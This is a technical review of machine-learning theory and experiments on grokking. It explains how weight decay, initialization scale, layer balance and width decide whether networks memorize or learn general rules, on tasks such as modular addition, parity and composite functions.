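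For two-class classification, they proved two results in the limit of large σ. Just before time (1/λ) log σ, the network gives the same answers as the largest-margin classifier on the initial NTK features. Soon after, the direction of its weights nearly satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin the network can reach with weights of a given size. A parallel result holds for squared error, with the smallest weights that fit the data in place of the largest margin.

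Training can stay lazy even while weight decay shrinks the weights a hundredfold, although laziness normally means that the weights hardly move. Weight decay by itself multiplies every weight by the same factor, e^(−λt), which changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction. The NTK therefore changes only in size, and the kernel solution stays the same.

The weights must change direction to fit the data, but only slightly while they are large. Suppose L = 2 and the weights have shrunk to s = σe^(−λt) times the fixed list. The output is then s² times the output of the fixed list with the same change of direction. The initial output is zero, so a small relative change δ in direction produces an output of about s²δ. An output of about 1 therefore requires δ to be about 1/s². The table gives this estimate for σ = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

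| Time as a share of (1/λ) log σ | Scale of the weights, s | Change of direction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 10 | 1% |
| 75% | 3.2 | 10% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 40% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% |

Near the end, the network can no longer fit its data without substantially changing the direction of its weights, and therefore its features. Weight decay lowers σ during training, which reduces the earlier product σ²α and moves the network from the lazy end of the range to the feature-learning end.

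By the same estimate, the scale s falls from 2 to ½ in a time of 1.4/λ for any σ, while the wait before this transition grows as log σ. The transition therefore takes about 30% as long as the wait for σ = 100 and about 10% as long for σ = 1,000,000. It is abrupt only relative to the wait, but researchers usually plot grokking on a logarithmic time axis, where even the 30% case looks like a jump.

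Lyu and colleagues also trained a two-layer network of 1,024 ReLU neurons on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. They used cross-entropy loss, gradient descent on all the training pairs at once, and a weight decay λ of 0.0001. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy stayed close to chance until it jumped to 100% at around ten million steps. With their learning rate of 0.002, ten million steps correspond to a time of 20,000, or 2/λ, the order of magnitude the theory predicts. Enlarging the initial weights by factors of up to 100 or reducing the weight decay delayed the jump. Too much weight decay eventually made the training accuracy collapse.

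Without weight decay, the same network still generalized eventually, because minimizing cross-entropy slowly enlarges the margin by itself. Lyu and colleagues accelerated training by raising the learning rate as the loss fell, and test accuracy climbed from about 0% to 100% as the equivalent training time went from 10^100 to 10^10,000. Weight decay is thus unnecessary in principle, but in this set-up generalization would take impractically long without it.

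First-order conditions are necessary for the largest margin but not sufficient, so the proof leaves open the possibility that the network ends at a solution with a smaller margin. The theorem also doesn't cover Fourier features, which follow only from the separate margin result of Morwani and colleagues.

### What the late solution is good for

Lyu and colleagues identified both solutions for some simpler tasks. In one task, the model completes a 97 × 97 multiplication table, whose entries are ij/97², from a random 5% of its entries. The model writes the table as UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where U and V are square matrices of weights. In the lazy phase, it returns the right value for every entry it has seen and for that entry's mirror image across the diagonal, and 0 for all the others, so it is a lookup table except for the mirror images.

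The late phase favours low-rank tables, which are sums of a few tables, each formed by multiplying every number in one list by every number in another. A multiplication table is a single such product, so 97 numbers describe all its 9,409 entries. The model fitted the observed entries in about 10 steps, but its error on the others fell sharply only after about a million steps. Lyu and colleagues proved that training eventually recovers approximately the right low-rank table with d rows if it observes on the order of d log² d entries. Ignoring constants, that is about 2,000 entries for d = 97. The experiment succeeded with about 470, fewer than the theorem covers.

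Another task was to classify lists of 100,000 entries, each +1 or −1, by a rule that uses only three of the entries. The model was a diagonal linear network, the kind Woodworth and colleagues analysed. The lazy solution needs on the order of 3 × 100,000 examples, while the late solution needs on the order of 3² × log 100,000, or about 100. The network quickly fitted its 256 training examples, failed on new inputs for a long time, and then reached 100% test accuracy. A single run passed from one kind of solution to the other, whereas Woodworth and colleagues had obtained the two kinds from different initial weights.

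The move to feature learning can also lower a network's test accuracy, which Lyu and colleagues call misgrokking. They constructed a classification task in which a linear rule separates the classes by a wide margin and generally uses all the inputs. The lazy solution suits this rule, and a network trained on 32 examples reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. After much longer training, the network moved from the lazy solution to one that relied on few inputs, and its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the level of guessing.

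Whether the lazy solution or the feature-learning solution generalizes depends on the target. Misgrokking shows that the lazy solution is not always the one that memorizes, and that feature learning does not always improve generalization.

### Weight decay after the training data are fitted

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) describes the effect of slight weight decay without assuming a lazy start. A network with many more weights than training examples usually has infinitely many weight settings that fit the data exactly, and these typically form a continuous surface. Training first behaves almost as if there were no weight decay and reaches a point on that surface. Weight decay then pulls the weights towards zero. The loss gradient cancels any movement off the surface, because such movement raises the training loss. The weights therefore drift along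 the surface, steadily shrinking, over a time on the order of 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay strength.

This analysis covers more types of network than that of Lyu and colleagues and doesn't require large initial weights. It also follows the weights to the end of training, whereas their theorem only locates a moment shortly after the transition. However, it excludes classification tasks that the network can fit perfectly, because the weights then grow without limit unless something restrains them. Its theorem also covers only the size of the weights; whether the test loss falls during the drift depends on whether smaller weights suit the target.

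In one experiment, Boursier and colleagues completed a 20 × 20 table of rank 3 from half its entries, with λ = 0.001. The model fitted the known entries by about time 1, using many components. At about time 100, all but three components began to shrink, and by about time 10,000 the remaining three matched those of the true table. In a second experiment, a network of 100 ReLU neurons fitted ten points from a curve made of three straight-line bends. By time 1 it had nearly fitted the points but generalized poorly. By about time 100,000 it had moved to a function with smaller weights, which fitted the points and generalized much better.

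Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay, but Kumar and colleagues report such a case on their quadratic task. The disagreement is probably about what counts as having fitted the data. Without weight decay, the weights stop changing once the training loss is exactly zero, so Boursier and colleagues are right about runs that reach that point before generalizing. In the runs by Kumar and colleagues, the training loss was low but not zero, and the remaining error was enough to keep changing the features.

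### Delays without new features

The surface argument also applies to linear regression, which has no features to change. Suppose the model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the weights start at (0, 5). The only training example is x = (1, 0), with the answer 1. Gradient descent quickly brings w₁ close to 1. The example gives no information about w₂, so the prediction for the new input (0, 1) starts at 5 and falls only through weight decay, as 5e^(−λt). If the right answer there is 0, the squared error starts at 25 and falls to 0.25 at time 2.3/λ. With λ = 0.001, this takes 2,300 units of time, although the model almost fits its training example after about 5. Between those times, weight decay only shrinks w₂ from its arbitrary starting value.

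The way researchers measure accuracy can also produce a delay. Lyu and colleagues describe a proof by Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai that linear regression shows a sharp jump in test accuracy if a prediction counts as correct when its error is below a small threshold. Suppose the training and test losses both fall as e^(−t), but the test loss starts 100 times higher. The test loss then crosses any given threshold about 4.6 units of time after the training loss, even though the way the model learns hasn't changed. In a task where one network imitates another, Kumar and colleagues found that the accuracy curves appeared to show grokking for some thresholds and not for others, while the loss curves were unremarkable.

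These examples, and the grokking that Miller and colleagues produced in linear regression, contradict the claim that delayed generalization always marks a move to feature learning. But they don't provide an alternative explanation for grokking in modular addition. The lower bound by Mohamadi and colleagues applies to a symmetric fixed kernel however long training lasts. In the classification form, accuracy doesn't depend on an adjustable threshold, because the answer is the candidate with the highest score.

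### Rounding errors, phase transitions and learning rates

Prieto and colleagues argued in 2025 that networks without weight decay often fail to grok because of rounding errors in the softmax, the formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities. With two possible answers, the probability of the right one is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e^(−17) rounds to exactly 1. Once z passes about 17, the computed probability is therefore 1, and the part of the gradient that would raise the right answer's score disappears. Training can then stall after memorization, before the features have changed. On this account, weight decay helps by keeping the scores small enough to avoid these rounding errors. The account is compatible with the view that the late phase consists of feature learning, since it concerns what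 prevents that phase.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, disagree more directly about the early phase. They add random noise to gradient descent, let training run until the statistics of the weights settle, and calculate how the result depends on the amount of data, the noise and the width. Their two tasks are modular addition with squaring neurons and fitting a target that combines a linear and a cubic function of the input's component along a single direction.

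They compare this transition to the condensation of water vapour. With little data, each neuron's weights vary randomly around values unrelated to the target. Beyond a critical point, some neurons specialize in the target while others stay as they were, like droplets forming in vapour. With still more data, all the neurons specialize. For the cubic task, the state depends on a quantity proportional to n²/N, where n is the number of training examples and N the number of neurons. Doubling the data changes this quantity as much as dividing the number of neurons by four.

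Rubin and colleagues agree that the networks need new features to reach the better state. But in their theory the neurons adapt gradually to the task before the transition, so the early state isn't strictly lazy. Their main approximation also removes the difference between training and test error. The theory therefore describes how features change abruptly as the amount of training data increases, but not the delay between fitting and generalizing in a single training run.

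In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) accept that grokking is a move from lazy to feature learning and ask what speeds it up. They point to the effective learning rate, the size of the training steps relative to the size of the weights. If doubling all of a network's weights leaves its output unchanged, as happens with certain normalization layers, the effective learning rate under gradient descent is the learning rate divided by the squared length of the weight vector. Halving the weights then has the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate. Weight decay could therefore bring on grokking by making the steps relatively larger, even if small weights had no other benefit.

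To test this, Lyle and colleagues trained transformers with one attention block on 20% of the addition table modulo 117. They kept the length of the weight vectors fixed so that they could set the effective learning rate directly. Most networks fitted the training pairs within about a thousand steps. They report that raising the effective learning rate could induce grokking at any point in training, and that the rates that did so also made the features change faster. So the task alone doesn't fix the length of the delay, and the change in features is a plausible trigger for grokking. But a higher learning rate affects every part of the network at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the change in features as the cause.

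## How initialization scale decides which solution forms

Larger initial weights delay grokking, so the initialization scale σ affects when a network finds a general rule. A network that has memorized its training data can still find the rule later if weight decay or some remaining loss keeps moving its weights. If neither does, the network keeps the solution it has, as the diagonal network of Woodworth and colleagues does, so σ can decide whether it ever finds the rule.

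### Parity of a string of any length

In the streaming parity task, a network reads a string of zeros and ones, one symbol at a time, and has to output 0 if the number of ones so far is even and 1 if it is odd. A rule with two states solves the task for strings of any length. It starts in the state "even", switches states at every 1, and keeps its state at every 0. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network on this task. A recurrent network keeps a list of hidden values and updates it after each symbol using the same weights. Theirs had 100 hidden neurons and small initial weights, and was trained on all 2,046 strings of one to ten symbols. It learned to answer correctly on strings of up to 10,000 symbols, although a network that failed from the eleventh symbol on would have fitted the training data equally well.

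To find out what the network had learned, they interpreted its hidden values as the states of a finite automaton, which has a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. They recorded the hidden values after every string and assigned two strings to the same state if these values were nearly equal. The next hidden values depend only on the current ones and the next symbol, so the network gives the same answers for two strings in the same state whenever the same symbols follow both.

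Early in training the automaton had few states, because small weights make all the hidden values similar. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string, which is equivalent to a lookup table. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Eventually every transition led back to an existing state, and the test loss dropped at the same moment for all the lengths that van Rossem and Saxe checked. The average distance between hidden values grew throughout training, so the states did not merge just because all the values were shrinking together.

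The final automaton still had far more than two states. Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard procedure that merges all states that give the same outputs for every future input, reduced it to exactly the two-state rule. The network had therefore learned the right algorithm, but with redundant states.

### Why gradient descent merges states

The strings 01 and 10 both contain a single 1, so the correct answer after any given continuation is the same for both. Let u be the distance between the network's hidden states after the two strings, and let s measure how strongly its later answer depends on that difference. The network's two answers differ by about su, but they should be identical according to the training data. Gradient descent can bring su to zero by shrinking u, which merges the two states, or by shrinking s, which leaves the states apart but removes the effect of their difference on the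 answer.

This is the earlier two-weight network f = ab with target 0, where the factors are now u, the distance between the states, and s. If both factors learn equally fast, u² − s² stays constant, so the factor that starts smaller goes to zero. For example, if u starts at 0.1 and s at 0.5, the states merge and s ends at 0.49. If the starting values are swapped, s goes to zero and the states end 0.49 apart.

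When the training data contain N continuations of the two strings, all N of them act on the same u, but each has its own s. The states then merge if u² is less than rN times the average of s², where r is the speed at which the hidden values learn relative to the later outputs. Van Rossem and Saxe estimate both sides for an untrained network and arrive at the condition

C < N · G^(n−m).

G is the average factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks the distances between hidden values. It is below 1, and smaller initial weights make it smaller. m is the length of the shorter of the two strings, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. C is an unknown constant that depends on the network's design. The exponent arises because u² starts roughly proportional to G^m and s² to G^n.

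Here n is 0 because the answer given immediately after a string counts as a continuation of length zero. For m = 5, the factor G^(−5) is 32 if G = 0.5 and 100,000 if G = 0.1. The network with smaller weights can therefore merge the same two states with about 1/3,000 as many continuations.

The condition also requires the two strings to agree on every continuation in the training data. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged in the experiment agreed on all future answers. In this task, two strings with the same parity now will have the same parity after any continuation, so agreement on the current answer guarantees agreement on all later ones. Parity is therefore a favourable case, because a merger that preserves the training answers can't be wrong. In other tasks, two states can give the same answer now and different ones later. Van Rossem and Saxe also trained networks on randomly generated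 automata with up to seven states and report similar results.

Mergers also began only once m had reached a certain length, as the condition predicts, which explains why duplicate states for short strings survive. The derivation considers only two states that are already close together and treats the hidden values and later outputs as freely adjustable. It includes no noise, and neither the derivation nor the experiment used weight decay, so merging doesn't depend on a penalty on the weights.

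### The boundary between the tree and the rule

Van Rossem and Saxe then varied the size of the training set and the initial weight scale. Every network fitted its training strings, but accuracy on 30 strings of length 100 jumped from 50%, the level of guessing, to 100% across a sharp boundary between settings. Networks with enough data and small enough initial weights ended as finite automata, and the rest ended as complete trees.

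This is good evidence that σ can determine whether an algorithm appears. Without weight decay, longer training would be unlikely to help a tree-like network whose training loss is already close to zero. The boundary also depends on the data, so no single value of σ separates the two outcomes.

The two sides resemble lazy training and feature learning, as van Rossem and Saxe point out, but a count of states doesn't show how far the features moved. Even the network that generalized began by building a tree, pulling apart hidden values that had started close together. Their explanation is that the hidden values for a longer string change faster, because the recurrent weights act on them more often. Two states that should merge can therefore move apart at first, when one changes faster than the other.

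The account relies on the network repeating the same update after every symbol, which a transformer doesn't do. In a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96, the number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell, but the number of distinct hidden states did not fall. These counts are only suggestive because they depend on a distance threshold that van Rossem and Saxe had to choose carefully.

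### Composed operations with one exception

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct experiment on transformers in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*. They used four symbols for the operations +5, +1, −2 and −8. Each input is a list of nine symbols that contains a number followed by two of these operators, and the other six are distractors. The network should apply the first operator to the number and the second to the result, so 50 followed by the symbols for +5 and +1 gives 56.

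Of the 16 possible pairs of operators, 14 followed this rule in training. For the pair (3, 4), the rule gives x − 10, but the training answer was x − 6. The pair (4, 3) did not occur in training. For this pair, a network that composes the two operations outputs x − 10, and one that treats it as equivalent to (3, 4) outputs x − 6. The table shows the results for increasingly large initial weights.

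| Initial weights | Answer for 50 with operators (4, 3) | What the network appears to have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | The four operations |
| Larger | 44 | One mapping for each unordered pair |
| Larger still, in deep networks | Unreliable | The individual training examples |

In the last row, the networks fell below 90% accuracy even on pairs from the training set when the numbers appeared in new positions.

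Zhang and colleagues drew the weights of each layer with a standard deviation of σ = d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the layer. The two-layer network they examined for the copying solution had γ = 0.5, the standard parameterization, which gives σ = 0.05 for a layer with 400 inputs. The network they examined for the composing solution had γ = 0.8, which gives σ ≈ 0.008 for a layer of the same size, so a sixfold reduction in scale was enough to change which solution the network learned.

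They repeated the comparison for transformers with different numbers of layers. For each of three random seeds, they trained with nine learning rates and kept the highest accuracy for each of the two answers, then averaged across the seeds. Their maps therefore show the best case for each answer at a given scale. They found the same trend in four runs with GPT-2, a larger transformer design from 2019, over a narrower range of scales.

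### Four mappings or ten

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by the number of mappings a network has to learn. A network that composes the operators needs four mappings, one for each operator. A network that ignores their order needs ten, because there are four pairs of identical operators and six unordered pairs of different ones. They argue that a network that starts with small weights has to enlarge them to gain capacity, so it settles on the solution that needs the least capacity, while a network that starts with larger weights already has enough for ten mappings.

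The internal evidence fits this account. In the composing network, the first attention layer carried the number to each operator separately, and the second combined the two results. In the copying network, the first layer combined the two operators before the number arrived and represented (3, 4) and (4, 3) almost identically, so later layers had little information to separate them. With small initial weights, the embeddings also arranged the numbers in order of size. The main directions of variation in these embeddings grew one after another and stopped growing once the network fitted its data, much as Nam and colleagues and Ziyin and colleagues describe for simpler models. This evidence consists only of patterns in attention and similarity, which is weaker than the removal experiments by Nanda and colleagues.

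Describing the copying solution as memorization is questionable. The four operations are all additions or subtractions, so their order never matters. In the training data, all five pairs that occur in both orders give the same answer in both, and a network that answers x − 6 for (4, 3) extends this pattern. The composing network has to store (3, 4) as an exception, in addition to its four mappings. Zhang and colleagues note that the unseen pair has no natural right answer. The experiment therefore shows that σ determines which of two general patterns the network learns, and that it learns the shorter one when the weights start small. The contrast between a rule and a table appears only at the largest scales.

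### Learning rate and weight decay

Learning rate and weight decay also affect which solution forms. In a three-layer transformer with the ordinary initial scale, γ = 0.5, increasing them produced more composed answers for (4, 3), on average over nine runs. For this test, Zhang and colleagues removed the exception and left both (3, 4) and (4, 3) out of the training data. The exception had made training unstable at high learning rates when the initial weights were small, because it conflicts with the individual operations that such networks learn.

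As in grokking, weight decay acts by lowering the scale of the weights. The strongest combination tested, a learning rate of 0.0006 and a weight decay of 0.3, would by itself halve every weight in under 4,000 steps. The learning rate also matters relative to the scale of the weights, because Adam's steps are about as large as the learning rate whatever the size of the gradient. A step of 0.00025 is 0.5% of a typical weight when σ = 0.05, but 3% when σ = 0.008. Reducing σ therefore also makes the steps larger relative to the weights, and Lyle and colleagues used this ratio to trigger grokking. The experiment on initial scale does not separate the effect of smaller initial weights from the effect of larger relative steps.

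The experiment can't show whether a copying network would ever learn to compose, because training was too short for weight decay to shrink the weights much. The two-layer networks trained for about 92,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.01 and a peak learning rate of 0.00025. In that time, weight decay alone could shrink the weights by no more than about a fifth. Bringing them from 0.05 down to 0.008 would take over 700,000 steps at the peak rate. The result therefore concerns which solution forms within a given amount of training. The parity networks, by contrast, had little left to change them once they had fitted their data.

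Zhang and colleagues also compared settings on three artificial language tasks: SCAN, which translates commands into actions, COGS, which translates sentences into logical forms, and PrOntoQA, which asks whether a chain of deductions is valid. Small initial weights with strong weight decay did better on all three than large initial weights with weak weight decay. With 20,000 training examples on COGS, both settings passed 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of combination but still differed clearly on new kinds, so the difference between the solutions wasn't visible in ordinary test accuracy. Each comparison changed the initialization and the weight decay together, so the gap can't be attributed to σ alone.

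### Recognizing that two things are the same

Initialization scale can also affect how much data a network needs to learn a general solution, rather than whether it can learn one. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, trained two-layer ReLU networks to judge whether two symbols are the same. Each symbol is a random list of d numbers. The training set uses only L different symbols, and every test uses new ones, so memorizing the training symbols does not help.

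They changed the output scale α instead of σ, and divided the learning rate by α², as Chizat and colleagues did. The network with the most feature learning had α = 1 in these units, which corresponds to μP, and the laziest had α = 100,000. Laziness in a two-layer network depends on σ²α, so varying α tests the same quantity as varying σ.

A short rule for the task needs only four neurons. Let P be the sum of all the entries in both symbols, and let Q be the sum of the first symbol's entries minus the sum of the second's. The rule computes

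f = |P| − ρ|Q|

and answers "same" if f is positive. Two ReLU neurons with opposite weights supply each absolute value. If the symbols are identical, Q is zero and the answer is always right. If they differ, a large ρ usually makes f negative: with ρ = 10, this happens for 94% of random pairs. Additional neurons that compare the symbols along other directions can catch the remaining cases.

Networks trained with α = 1 found weights of this kind. Neurons that favoured "same" had matching weights for the two symbols, and neurons that favoured "different" had opposite weights and a stronger influence on the output. From an approximate model of this training, Tong and Pehlevan derived a test accuracy of

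½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2)))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula holds for three or more symbols and gives 91% for three, 97% for five and 99.99% for ten. It doesn't contain d, and the accuracy in their simulations didn't depend on d either.

The lazy network can't form such weights, but it can still use statistical differences between the two kinds of input. For example, the sum P has twice the variance when the symbols are identical. To detect such differences, a kernel machine has to compare new symbols with the training symbols, and random symbols overlap by only about 1/√d, so each comparison carries little information when d is large. Tong and Pehlevan proved that the error of an infinitely wide lazy network falls at least as fast as e^(−L/d²), up to a constant. For d = 64, d² is 4,096, compared with about five symbols for the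 feature-learning network. This is an upper bound on the error, so it doesn't prove that a lazy network needs so many symbols, but the number needed in their simulations grew with d at a rate consistent with the bound.

With a few dozen symbols and a large d, the output scale determines whether the network can generalize to new symbols. With thousands of symbols, both lazy and feature-learning networks can. This differs from modular addition, where a symmetric fixed kernel needs a constant fraction of the table. The lazy network has an advantage on this task because random vectors overlap slightly, unlike one-hot symbols.

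Tong and Pehlevan repeated the experiment with images that contained two patterns of dots or two shapes made of five squares, and networks with smaller α again needed fewer training patterns. They then trained networks to judge whether two photographs from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, showed the same kind of object, and tested them on classes that had not occurred in training. Smaller α generally helped here too, but the network with the smallest α, and so the most feature learning, did worst. They suspect that it overfitted the individual photographs. This task also has no rule as short as the one for identical symbols, because the answer depends on what the objects look like.

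### Unequal scales between layers

A single initialization scale σ does not describe how initialization differs between layers. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) showed that these differences can speed up feature learning or prevent it, even when the network's initial output stays the same.

In a ReLU neuron with input weights w and output weight a, the gradient on w is proportional to a, so w moves faster when a is larger. A shorter w also needs less movement to turn by a given angle. For the same training errors, the neuron's direction therefore turns at a speed proportional to a/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The three starting points below all have a‖w‖ = 0.01, so their outputs are about the same size.

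| Starting point | a | ‖w‖ | Relative turning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small first layer | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Small output layer | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The first neuron's input weights, w, change direction 10,000 times as fast as the last neuron's. With a small first layer, the features can change completely while the weights overall hardly move. With a small output layer, training is lazy: it mostly adjusts the output weights, a, while the direction of w stays fixed. If the network has too few neurons to fit its data this way, the features change, but only after a delay.

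The nonlinearity explains why the first row differs from the earlier example from Nam and colleagues, in which f = ab was lazy because a started at 10 and b at 0. For a linear neuron, f = a(w · x), the kernel is a²(x · x′) + (w · x)(w · x′). If a is large, the first term dominates, and it doesn't depend on w, so the kernel stays fixed while w turns. For a ReLU neuron, the kernel is zero unless the neuron is active on both inputs. Turning w changes which inputs activate the neuron, which changes the kernel.

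Kunin and colleagues confirmed this in the imitation task of Chizat and colleagues. Among networks with small initial outputs, those with relatively small initial weights in the first layer had the lowest test loss. For linear networks, by contrast, they found from exact solutions that rapid feature learning requires balanced layers. Their nonlinear theory covers only two-layer networks trained with infinitely small steps, so the evidence for deeper networks comes from experiments.

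In one of these experiments, Kunin and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic and reduced the initial variance of its embedding, which contains less than 6% of the network's weights. The network then grokked significantly sooner. It also groks without the change, so the smaller variance affects when the algorithm appears rather than whether it does. The result suggests that how fast the embedding learns limits how soon the network groks, as one would expect if the embedding has to supply the waves that later layers combine.

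In another experiment, the same kind of change affected how many examples a network needed to learn an artificial classification task with a hierarchy of hidden rules. Speeding up the first layer could lower that number, and slowing it down could raise it. If the size of the training set were fixed between the lower and higher numbers, the balance between layers would decide whether the network generalizes.

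### Small initial weights in practice and in language models

Training starts slowly from very small weights, so van Rossem and Saxe set the initial hidden values of their recurrent network to one to shorten the time it spent stuck near zero. For the randomly generated automata, they reduced the initial weights by a further factor of four and raised the learning rate from 0.02 to 0.05. Higher learning rates can make training unstable, as they did in runs with the exception (3, 4).

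Zhang and colleagues also varied the initial scale when pretraining a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. They trained GPT-2 Medium on 40 billion tokens, once on code from GitHub and once on a mixture of code and Wikipedia. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Smaller initial weights gave a lower final perplexity on both datasets.

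On code, the model with small initial weights overtook the one with larger initial weights after about 2 billion tokens. On the mixture, this took about 30 billion tokens, three quarters of the run, so a developer who stopped at 20 billion would have concluded that larger initial weights were better.

Zhang and colleagues take the earlier crossover on code as a sign that small initial weights favour reasoning, and they suggest larger ones for tasks that mostly require memorizing text. Perplexity is weak evidence for this, because a model can predict code better by learning either general procedures or common phrases and formats. Code also differs from encyclopedia articles in many other ways. The crossover does show that initial scale can still affect a language model's performance after tens of billions of tokens.

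Their experiment on ordinary addition comes closer to testing for a rule. They trained transformers to add two numbers between 0 and 999 but left out every sum with both numbers between 400 and 600, about 4% of all pairs. A network that relies on similar training examples should fail in the middle of the gap. Networks with small initial weights or strong weight decay generally added correctly there, while those with large initial weights or weak weight decay did not generalize perfectly. The pattern held for both a two-layer transformer and GPT-2. However, these models learned only addition, whereas a language model has to learn such rules alongside everything else in its training text.

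## How width helps or hinders a structured solution

Adding neurons to a hidden layer gives a network more random starting points and room for more features. Under some parameterizations, it also makes training lazier. The first two effects can help the network find a compact algorithm, but lazier training can prevent that, so width alone doesn't determine which solution the network learns.

### How many neurons the Fourier algorithm needs

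In principle, three neurons are enough to add two numbers modulo any odd p. For the squaring neurons with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° described earlier, and a frequency of 1, the score of answer c is proportional to

cos²(π(a−b)/p) × cos(2π(a+b−c)/p).

The first factor is never zero when p is odd, so the right answer always scores highest. But for p = 97 its lead over the next-highest answer can be less than a millionth of the largest score, and training would be very unlikely to find weights that precise.

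Using more frequencies increases the right answer's lead over the other answers. Averaged over all frequencies, the right answer leads every other answer by at least a quarter of the largest possible score. A random sample of frequencies comes close to this average if its size is proportional to log p, as in the result by McCracken and colleagues. With three neurons per frequency, the width needed for a comfortable lead therefore grows only as log p.

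Stricter requirements take more neurons. The table gives the numbers for squaring networks with p = 97.

| Requirement | Neurons needed | Neurons known to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer scores highest | not worked out here | 3 |
| The margin is the largest possible | at least 48 | 384 |
| The outputs are exactly p for the right answer and 0 for the others | at least 97 | 388 |

For the largest margin, *Feature emergence via margin maximization* proves that the network needs at least one neuron for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies, and *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* proves that 4(p − 1) neurons are enough. The second number may not be the smallest possible, and it rises steeply with the number of summands, to 2,944 neurons for adding four numbers modulo 47. For exact outputs, Mohamadi and colleagues use 8p neurons in general and at most 4p when p is odd.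 Any exact solution needs at least p neurons, because the p outputs are linearly independent functions and each is a weighted sum of the same hidden values.

The minimum width of a ReLU network grows with the number of symbols it has to add. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) considers inputs of m symbols, where s are ones and the rest are zeros. As s rises from 0 to m, the correct sum modulo p cycles about m/p times. Each ReLU neuron can change the slope of the scores at only one value of s, so the width has to grow at least in proportion to m/p. For m = 2 the bound is negative, so it rules out no width.

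### Why trained networks need more

Gradient descent places frequencies and phases less neatly than a construction does. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) trained ReLU networks of nine widths, from 16 to 512 neurons, on modular arithmetic. Networks with up to 128 neurons did not reach near-perfect accuracy, while those with 192 or more exceeded 99% in all three runs at each width.

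The networks that fell short were more than lookup tables. At 128 neurons the input weights already formed square waves like those in the wider networks. At every width, models extracted from the weights at an earlier checkpoint were also much more accurate than the network at that checkpoint. This suggests that the narrower networks had learned features of the right kind but had too few of them, or combined them badly.

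Chance explains part of the extra width. A neuron's random starting weights largely decide which frequency it ends up with. If each neuron settled on one of the 48 frequencies for p = 97 independently and with equal probability, covering every frequency would take about 214 neurons on average.

The neurons' phases also have to balance. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) assigns random phases to ReLU neurons with fixed frequencies, sets each output phase to the sum of the two input phases, and proves that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the width N grows. But random phases cancel only on average. If all the neurons share one frequency, the expected scores of neighbouring answers differ by about 1/p², and the random error in this difference is about 1/(p√N). By this estimate, the width has to grow as p² when the phases are random, although three neurons with well-chosen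 phases would be enough.

### More neurons as more random starts

The value of extra random starts is easier to calculate for sparse parity, where the label is the product of k unknown entries among the input's d entries. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) analysed ReLU networks in which each hidden neuron starts with a weight of 1 on s randomly chosen entries and 0 on the rest. Training can then change all the weights.

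A neuron is lucky if its s entries include all k relevant ones, which happens with probability about (s/d)^k. It then has to pick out the relevant entries from s candidates instead of d, so it needs on the order of s^(k−1) examples instead of d^(k−1). With d = 100, k = 4 and s = 25, about one neuron in 310 is lucky, and it needs about 1/64 as many examples. The chance of having at least one lucky neuron is 3% in a network of 10 neurons, 28% in a network of 100, and 96% in a network of 1,000.

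A larger s therefore reduces the width needed but increases the number of examples needed. If s is a fixed share of d, the theorem for even k needs a width that doesn't depend on d, but more than d^k examples. If s is a constant, about d² log d examples are enough, but the width has to grow as d^k. Edelman and colleagues also proved that gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients will probably fail on some parity unless the product of the numbers of weights, training steps and examples is large enough compared with the number of possible parities.

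A network of width d^k has more neurons than there are possible sets of k positions, but it still relies on feature learning to need fewer examples than a kernel machine. A kernel machine needs on the order of d^k examples however many random features it has, because it can't concentrate on the useful ones. Training the network enlarges and refines the neurons that were useful by chance at initialization.

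To test this, Edelman and colleagues ran about 200,000 training runs with widths from 10 to 100,000 and training sets from 100 to 1,000,000 examples. For each combination in their main grid, they counted how many of 50 runs succeeded. Wider networks succeeded more often with the same amount of data, needed less data to succeed reliably, and took fewer training steps. With enough width, networks generalized perfectly from far fewer than d^k examples. Standard random initial weights gave similar results to sparse ones, although starting each neuron with two nonzero weights worked best.

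More data didn't help as consistently. At some widths, a larger training set lowered the success rate or slowed training, but this effect disappeared in wider networks. Near the smallest workable training sets, some runs grokked.

These results count against the idea that spare capacity leads networks to memorize. The widest networks had far more weights than they needed to store their training sets, yet they learned the rule more often than narrower ones. However, all the runs used the same hyperparameters, so the strength of feature learning may also have changed with width.

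### Infinitely wide networks that learn features

Under the 1/√N output scaling, widening a network eventually turns it into a kernel machine, whereas under μP its features still change during training. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* proves that, for the parameterizations it studies, an infinitely wide network either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, provided that training is stable and the output changes at all.

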